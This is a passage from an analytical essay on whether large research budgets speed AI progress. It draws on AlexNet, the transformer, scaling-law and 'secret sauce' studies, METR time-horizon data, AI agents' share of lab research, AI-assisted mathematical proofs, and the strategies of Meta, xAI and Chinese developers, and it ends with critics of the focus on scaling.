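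The AlexNet paper predicted that its results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster graphics chips and larger datasets. AlexNet combined several new techniques with a type of network that LeCun had developed in the 1980s. A talented team with the same design in 1992 would not have had the chips or images needed to train it.

More money did not guarantee better results. Earlier in 2012 a Google team had trained a very large network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, and it learned to recognise cats, among other things. The next year Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. Google had spent much more than necessary because its team used the wrong kind of processor. Ng worked on both projects, so the savings came from better knowledge of the hardware rather than from a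 different group of brilliant researchers.

### The transformer

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. Most earlier language programs read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words together and calculates how strongly each one bears on the others, so chips that do many calculations at once can train it much faster.

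The team trained its largest model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, put the cost of training the original transformer at about $900. Many university laboratories could have paid that much for the final training run.

But the team had tried many versions before that run, and Google paid for the machines, the software and the salaries. They also trained the model on sentences that people had already translated, many of them for the European Parliament at public expense. The $900 covers only the last step, as does the price of the two graphics cards used for AlexNet.

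"Attention Is All You Need" gives an unusually clear account of who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed using attention in place of word-by-word processing, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the central details. The other four, including an intern named Aidan Gomez, tested variants and wrote much of the software. Krizhevsky and Gomez were both students when they did their best-known work, so a sponsor who tried in 2009 to hire the field's few proven geniuses would have missed them.

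### How close were the rivals?

If someone else would soon have made the same discovery, the field didn't depend on the person who made it first. Such cases are common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and two had nine.

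A sponsor also gains less when more groups are already pursuing an idea. Suppose each group has a constant chance of making the discovery and would take ten years on average if it worked alone. With two groups, the average wait is five years, and losing one adds another five. With ten groups, the average wait is one year, and losing one adds only about six weeks. Paying for two more groups saves two and a half years if there are already two, but two months if there are already ten. Extra money therefore helps most with ideas that few people are pursuing, provided somebody can tell which ones deserve it.

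AlexNet had at least one close rival. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had trained networks of this type on graphics chips. In 2011 their networks recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did in the same test. The group had not yet entered the ImageNet contest but had most of what it needed. In the 2013 contest, most of the leading entrants used networks like AlexNet, but they had already seen it win. Without the Toronto team, the breakthrough would probably have come a year or two later.

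The transformer's closest rival was a translation system that a Facebook team published in May 2017, a month before Google published the transformer. It also processed many words in parallel and used attention, but it relied on a different kind of network for the rest and was somewhat less accurate. Bengio's group in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and other researchers had been extending it since. Because several teams were working on the same problem with related methods, someone else would probably have found a similar design before long.

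These dates don't prove that anyone could have done the work. The rivals had similar training, read the same papers and, in several cases, knew each other. A field may need a few dozen such people even if it can spare any one of them. In 2004, when so few groups believed in neural networks, losing Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together might have delayed progress by many years. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also exclude ideas that only one person ever had, because nobody can show how much later someone else would have had them.

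### Buying research labour from AI systems

Until recently, a laboratory that wanted another excellent researcher had to spend years training one or outbid another employer. This bidding led to the record pay offers of 2025. Laboratories can now also spend money on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A developer with a capable model can run another copy wherever it has spare chips.

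According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The tenth of researchers who used the most AI used more than $7,000 a day.

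A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a good researcher's. People stepped in at least once in over half the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reports more experiments per researcher than ever before, but its supply of compute had also grown.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out how the company tries to measure the share of its research that AI does, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under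 close direction. Claude did not carry out any of the work without human involvement for the whole process, from spotting a problem to putting the solution into use.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure the effect on progress. If Claude tends to lead the easier tasks, those tasks may contribute less than a quarter of the progress. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, based on internal messages and documents, with its own models as judges.

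METR's investigation comes closer to measuring that effect. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers little weight. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

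Even on METR's lower figure, Anthropic has gained useful research effort from its models without finding more people like Hinton. However, Infobae reports that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, so much of that effort still depends on people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion this way: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

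### Ten thousand agents and a famous equation

Mathematics offers a clearer test, because the problems are old and a computer can check the answers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the speed somewhere in a smooth flow could become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

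OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On 1 September, its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

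Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this figure was the public price of all the text the agents produced, on every problem they tried. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost about $6.5 million, which is about 34 minutes of spending on a budget of $100 billion a year.

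The agents had earlier work to draw on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years showing that a carefully shaped outside force could make a fluid break down. In August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used this approach to prove breakdown for the Euler equations. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's statement that its approach differs from his and Alpöge's.

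Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reports that the two sides announced their results within hours of each other. Because of the rumour, the results were not independent discoveries, but they do show that a small team could compete with 10,000 agents. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Buckmaster's view that the important news was how much one mathematician and an AI model could now do in a month. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI and proved, with a lot of help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, according to a post by the mathematician Terence Tao.

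Tao had warned in September that even a rumour of progress could now set off a huge AI effort to finish the work first, and that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas. Massive funding could slow a field down this way even without drawing researchers away from it. If the few people with original ideas keep them secret, everyone else has less to build on. Nobody has measured this effect yet.

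### One mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude and guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

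This partly fits the sceptics' view, since one highly trained person led the work. But the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so talent had not been enough. The new factor was the model, and Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on compute. As with AlexNet, a small team got the result with a tool that other people had spent a lot of money to build. In the terms used earlier, the money raised b, the number of decisive ideas per person, without raising N.

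AI research is harder to automate with agents than mathematics is. Agents working on a proof can try thousands of approaches and let a computer reject the failures. Testing an idea for a better AI model requires experiments, some of them on very large models, and even a good result may not show whether the idea brings AGI nearer. The mathematical results therefore probably overstate how much AGI research a sponsor can get by paying for agents.

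### What people still decide

People chose the direction in all these cases. OpenAI's staff picked the Navier–Stokes problem, assigned some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. They later used an AI tool to gather each group's most useful findings and passed these on to the other groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

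If only people can make such choices, the time they spend on them limits how much AI labour can help. Suppose a leading researcher spends 20 per cent of the time choosing problems and judging results, and agents do the rest instantly. The researcher can then do five times as much, and buying more agents will not raise that further. If the choices take only 5 per cent of the time, the limit is twentyfold. A fixed group of researchers would then limit the benefit of a large budget, but research could still go much faster than it does now.

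AI may also change how much progress depends on a few researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at choosing goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than CIFAR's in 2004, when it backed a whole approach that most experts had given up on.

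## What spending has bought in AI since 2012

Over the past decade, the compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. Cheaper computing contributed 1.5-fold a year and higher investment 2.5-fold. Over ten years, that compounds to about 58-fold from cheaper computing and about 9,500-fold from higher investment. If budgets had stayed level, developers would have missed nearly all of the growth in compute.

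The case that money speeds up AI starts from the rising cost of training. AlexNet's creators needed two graphics cards in 2012, whereas the compute to train a leading model now costs about $500 million, which no university group could pay. If the extra compute made the models better, AI would have advanced much less on small budgets. Sceptics can reply that better ideas produced most of the improvement, or that developers could have got the same results for much less money.

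### How performance depends on compute

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word. A scaling law describes how the rest falls as developers use more compute:

L = E + a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, E the unavoidable part and C the compute. Researchers find the constants a and b by training models of many sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put E at 1.9 and b at 0.093 for small modern models. A model with a loss of 2.9 therefore has an avoidable loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.093), or 81 per cent, of that, so the total loss falls to 2.71. Another tenfold increase brings it to 2.55. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 1,700 times the original compute.

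These returns diminish steeply, but companies still pay for them because they are predictable. A developer can train small models cheaply and use them to estimate how well a much larger one will do. A slightly lower error rate can also matter a great deal. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the task without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it does so 61 per cent of the time.

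In these experiments, researchers change the compute and keep the method the same, so the results are good evidence that compute causes the improvement. But rival companies' models differ in many other ways, including their training data and the skill of the people who built them.

### Compute or company secrets?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from these other influences. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from, then fitted this equation:

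ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y, adjusted for lucky guesses. The period term captures methods that the whole field adopted over time, and the developer term captures whatever one company did better than others, the "secret sauce". The model term covers everything else. Mertens and colleagues found that β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, or one of 90 per cent to 95 per cent.

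For the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. The top score rose from 30.2 per cent, achieved by Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first part of the period, to 84.6 per cent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. The table breaks down this improvement.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
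| The company's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 made less efficient use of its compute than OpenAI's other models would suggest.

The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues used a website's rough estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed, that would take about 2.2 billion chip-hours, or around $9 billion at $4 an hour. OpenAI's costs for all of 2024 were $12.48 billion, so the estimate is probably much too high. If the true figure was a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, still three times that of shared methods. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates,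 compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

Across all 809 models, compute mattered less. It explained 32 per cent of the differences in performance, company-specific methods explained 14 to 18 per cent, and features of particular models explained nearly half. In some samples of models from major developers, the company share reached 34 per cent. Even within one company, models near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much compute as models near the top to perform equally well.

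Efficiency varied most among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient. The compute major developers needed to score 15 per cent also fell about 50-fold. Google's Flan UL2 was the first model to reach that score, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with the least compute.

But some of this efficiency depended on earlier spending. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and training the smaller version to imitate the original. By the study's formula, the larger model took roughly 300 times as much compute, none of which counts towards Minitron's total. Small, cheap models are therefore weak evidence that a field could do without large, expensive ones.

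The study also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including this kind of reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest influence. Reasoning also costs money, so spending may matter just as much even if training compute matters less.

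### Better methods that pay off at scale

Algorithmic progress may itself depend on large budgets. An earlier study estimated that developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

They first took a small modern transformer and removed improvements, such as newer ways to adjust the network during training, one at a time. Most of these improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together had cut it by less than a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from all the changes since the older designs gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

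To find the source of the missing gains, the team trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The other change corrected the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The mistake had little effect on small models but more on large ones.

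Gundlach and colleagues then worked out the gains at 1.3 × 10²² calculations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers cuts the calculations needed by a factor of 352, the better balance by 3.7, and the remaining improvements by 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

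At 10¹⁶ calculations, the same decade of inventions reduces the computation needed by only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would have provided about a 32-fold gain over ten years. A laboratory that stayed at that small scale would have gained more from waiting for better chips than from all the new methods.

If this is right, some of the gains people credit to clever ideas would have been far smaller without large budgets. A cut in spending would also do more damage than the loss of compute suggests, because developers would get less out of the methods they already have. These results give some support to the link between compute and algorithmic progress that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed in their forecasts.

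It is less clear that researchers need large budgets to find better methods. The 2022 correction to OpenAI's advice did need a large budget. The advice had been wrong partly because it came from small models, and DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with 16 billion parameters, to correct it. But the transformer's inventors spent about $900 on their final training run, and its advantage was already eightfold in Gundlach's tiny models. A small laboratory could have seen that the transformer was better, but not how much better it would become.

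The 88 per cent also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. By the usual rule for balancing size and data, training it takes about 10¹⁷ calculations, so the team extended its curves about 100,000-fold to reach the 2023 level. A small error in the slope becomes a large error over that distance, so the exact multiples could be well off. The two large-scale changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction. Few researchers have tried to optimise large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

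The team's total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better training data, which the team did not test, may explain part of the difference. Genewein and colleagues, citing other research, credit efficiency gains largely to many small changes instead of a few breakthroughs. The disagreement matters for funding because small changes that work at every scale would help poor laboratories as much as rich ones.

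### How fast task lengths have grown

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what the models can now do, which efficiency figures don't show. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent then tries each task six times. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, which METR finds by fitting a curve to the results.

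AI models' time horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a capable model.

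Task lengths have also been growing faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. By November, after METR had added harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching task lengths of up to 27 hours. At that rate, task lengths grow tenfold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold at the January estimate for the whole record.

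The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the time horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

A larger problem is that METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Its November update added some tasks that need judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful.

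Real research is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the longest tasks AI systems could complete 80 per cent of the time in their work inside AI developers were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 to 41 times higher. But performance on real work is also improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026.

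### Are returns per dollar falling?

If investment grows 2.5-fold a year and task lengths grow tenfold, each dollar buys four times as much task length as it did a year earlier. But a system that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily eight times closer to AGI than one that can do one-hour tasks. It may make more sense to assume that AGI is a certain number of doublings away and ask what each doubling costs.

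With investment growing at that rate and a doubling every 3.6 months, each doubling costs about 32 per cent more than the one before. At the older pace of one doubling every 196.5 days, each would cost about 64 per cent more. By this measure, returns per dollar are still falling, but more slowly than before.

Figures from Anthropic also suggest falling returns. Naam reports METR's estimate that the company's models gained points on an internal capability index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, compared with about $4.1 billion in all of 2025, so it was spending about 2.9 times as fast. Points gained per dollar therefore fell by roughly a third, even though progress sped up. The progress and spending figures don't cover exactly the same periods, and some of the extra money went on higher chip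 prices.

The "secret sauce" data contain a similar sign. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 75 per cent among major developers' smaller models, but to only about 61 per cent among their larger ones. However, each group had just 61 models, and Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of compute over time.

Falling returns are what the research equation predicts, and nothing in these figures suggests that the extra money made progress slower.

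### Did spending cause the recent acceleration?

METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in its research, and ruled out extra compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also reasoned that a burst of hiring, a new collection of data or a single breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but would not explain why it had lasted a year.

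Naam reports a different conclusion from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute a large part of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending. They do not settle how much AI contributed. Outsiders can't easily decide between the two views because most of METR's key evidence is still secret.

The two explanations overlap because AI labour runs on compute. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day at customer prices, four times the August figure. That is about $600,000 over 250 working days. The tenth of researchers who used the most each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

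Even if METR is right about what caused the acceleration, a laboratory that couldn't afford these agents would have missed much of it. OpenAI charges customers more for the agents than it spends to run them, but an outside laboratory would have to pay the customer price.

### Meta and xAI

The companies that spend most on compute and staff don't always have the best models, and Meta is the clearest example. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B as the first open model to approach the leaders in 2023. But Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company responded by spending heavily on people.

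In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to run a new laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but *The New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta.

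Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored it 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had not scored the more capable Muse Wonder Full, and Meta claims leading results on tasks that agents carry out. Still, 16 months of exceptionally high pay had not produced a model near the top of this index.

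The comparison is weaker evidence about research budgets than it seems. Much of Meta's equipment serves its social networks, and its AI laboratory probably has less compute than OpenAI's. Meta also offered record pay because its results were weak. A company that is behind has the strongest reason to outbid its rivals, so high pay can accompany poor models even if the new staff improve them. Nobody knows how Muse Wonder would have scored without the new staff.

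Meta's case is evidence that a rich sponsor can't succeed just by hiring the few people who matter. Staff who move to a new company need time to build its tools and learn to work together, and they may leave behind colleagues who contributed to their earlier success.

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how quickly money can bring a newcomer to the front of the field. Musk founded it in 2023, and the following year it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months, a project no university could have afforded. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

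The lead did not last, and by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, despite heavy spending by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In *AI #196*, thezvi suggests in passing, without giving an argument, that SpaceX should probably "give up and serve the compute", meaning rent its machines to others. Meta's and xAI's records both suggest that a huge budget lets a company compete at the frontier but does not determine who leads.

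### Cheaper followers

The best evidence against very large budgets comes from Chinese developers. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. The company put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, roughly a hundredth of what a leading run costs today.

That figure covers only the final run. If the run took 10 to 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute for V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. That is still very little, but in the "secret sauce" study, DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that it had no advantage. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek had found a uniquely cheap way to train models.

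Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, came closer to the leaders in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

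Moonshot succeeded partly by making its model much bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 and more than any earlier model that developers could download. It also isn't especially cheap to run. Willison quotes an average cost of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's success is therefore evidence that a lab doesn't need an American-sized budget, but it isn't evidence against scaling.

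Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, which users can't download. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long. The gap may be wider for some skills, since Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

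### What followers learn from leaders

Followers might spend less only because others have already paid for the exploration. Suppose a leading company tries ten methods at $100 million each and one works. A follower that knows which one worked can get the same result for $100 million. The follower's budget shows the cost of repeating an advance, which may be a tenth of the cost of making it.

The most direct way to learn from a leading developer is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

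Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have reason to emphasize distillation, and people close to the developers have reason to downplay it.

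Followers can also learn from a leader's results without copying its models' answers. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could become much better at mathematics by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, but rivals now knew that the idea worked and was worth their limited compute. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's announcement.

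Copying can't explain everything that followers achieve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in one public ranking for building web pages, ahead of the models it might have learned from. Moonshot also reports that one of its new design features gives the same performance with 20 per cent less training compute. The company publishes such methods, so the leaders can learn from it too.

If followers depend mainly on leaders, the leaders' spending does more for the field than their own results suggest, because it also funds part of their rivals' progress. If followers would have done nearly as well alone, much of that spending bought only a few months' lead. The evidence fits a mix of the two. Followers have repeatedly nearly caught up on smaller budgets, but none has stayed ahead for long, and no one has seen how fast they would advance without leaders to follow.

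### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Part of the correlation between spending and results arises because companies with good models attract more money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth slowed later that year, but the revenue still helped pay for compute.

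The companies with the most compute may also have the best staff, because able researchers prefer to work where compute is plentiful. Developers probably also save their best data and methods for their most expensive models. A comparison between models would then attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better staff and data. The developer term in the "secret sauce" equation removes lasting differences between companies, but not differences in data and methods between one company's large and small models.

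The expensive models that outsiders see are also a biased sample and are better than the average result of spending that much. A developer usually commits to a very large training run only after smaller tests have gone well, and it may never release a large model that disappoints.

In the scaling experiments, researchers chose the amount of compute themselves, so the finding that more compute makes a model better when the method is fixed still holds. It remains uncertain how much sooner the whole field advances when everyone has more money, because companies then bid for the same chips and people, repeat each other's experiments and learn from each other's results.

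To measure that, economists would need a change in funding or compute unrelated to how well the research was going. American export controls come fairly close. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, for strategic reasons and not because Chinese models were failing. Four years later, the best Chinese model was about three months behind. But Chinese companies still obtained some advanced chips, and they could study, and perhaps train on, the output of American models, whose developers faced no such restriction. The small gap therefore doesn't show that compute matters much less than the scaling laws imply.

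## Whether money has narrowed AI research

Several well-known AI researchers think the money spent on large language models has slowed progress toward AGI by drawing people away from better ideas. This is a modern form of the claim that funding backfires, and it resembles the fear of single approaches that participants expressed in 2009.

### The critics and their interests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the boldest version of the claim when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research, and other companies had followed. It had also created so much excitement about language models that nearly all the new resources went to them. Chollet added that the field moved faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousand times fewer people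 worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how much work it can do. To measure this, he designed a set of puzzles called ARC, later ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but the language models of the time did badly. Chollet thought they did badly because they retrieved memorised solutions. He preferred program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples, with a neural network suggesting promising steps.

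Chollet had reasons of his own to criticise OpenAI. It competed with Google, where he then worked, and he gave the interview to launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving ARC. He has since left Google and co-founded Ndea, a start-up that works on program synthesis.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, has made a milder complaint. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and left the industry with more companies than ideas. Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably gave them a better model, whereas research might not produce a new idea.

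But Sutskever didn't say that scaling had delayed AGI. He recalled that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computing power to prove them, a shortage he thinks has largely ended. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion and had no product, so he has an interest in persuading people that a new idea can beat a larger budget.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years and left in late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. *Europe's $1B AI bet* (IO+, 2026) quotes him as saying they "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world". LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models". These learn from the physical world and predict what matters in a scene, such as the path of a bouncing ball, rather than details such as the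 ball's texture.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), also calls language models a dead end. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. But in his best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that use more and more computing power win in the long run. He therefore objects to how developers use their computing power, not to how much of it they buy.

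All four critics have a stake in the approach they recommend. LeCun and Chollet left large companies to pursue theirs, which suggests they are sincere.

### Has AI research become less varied?

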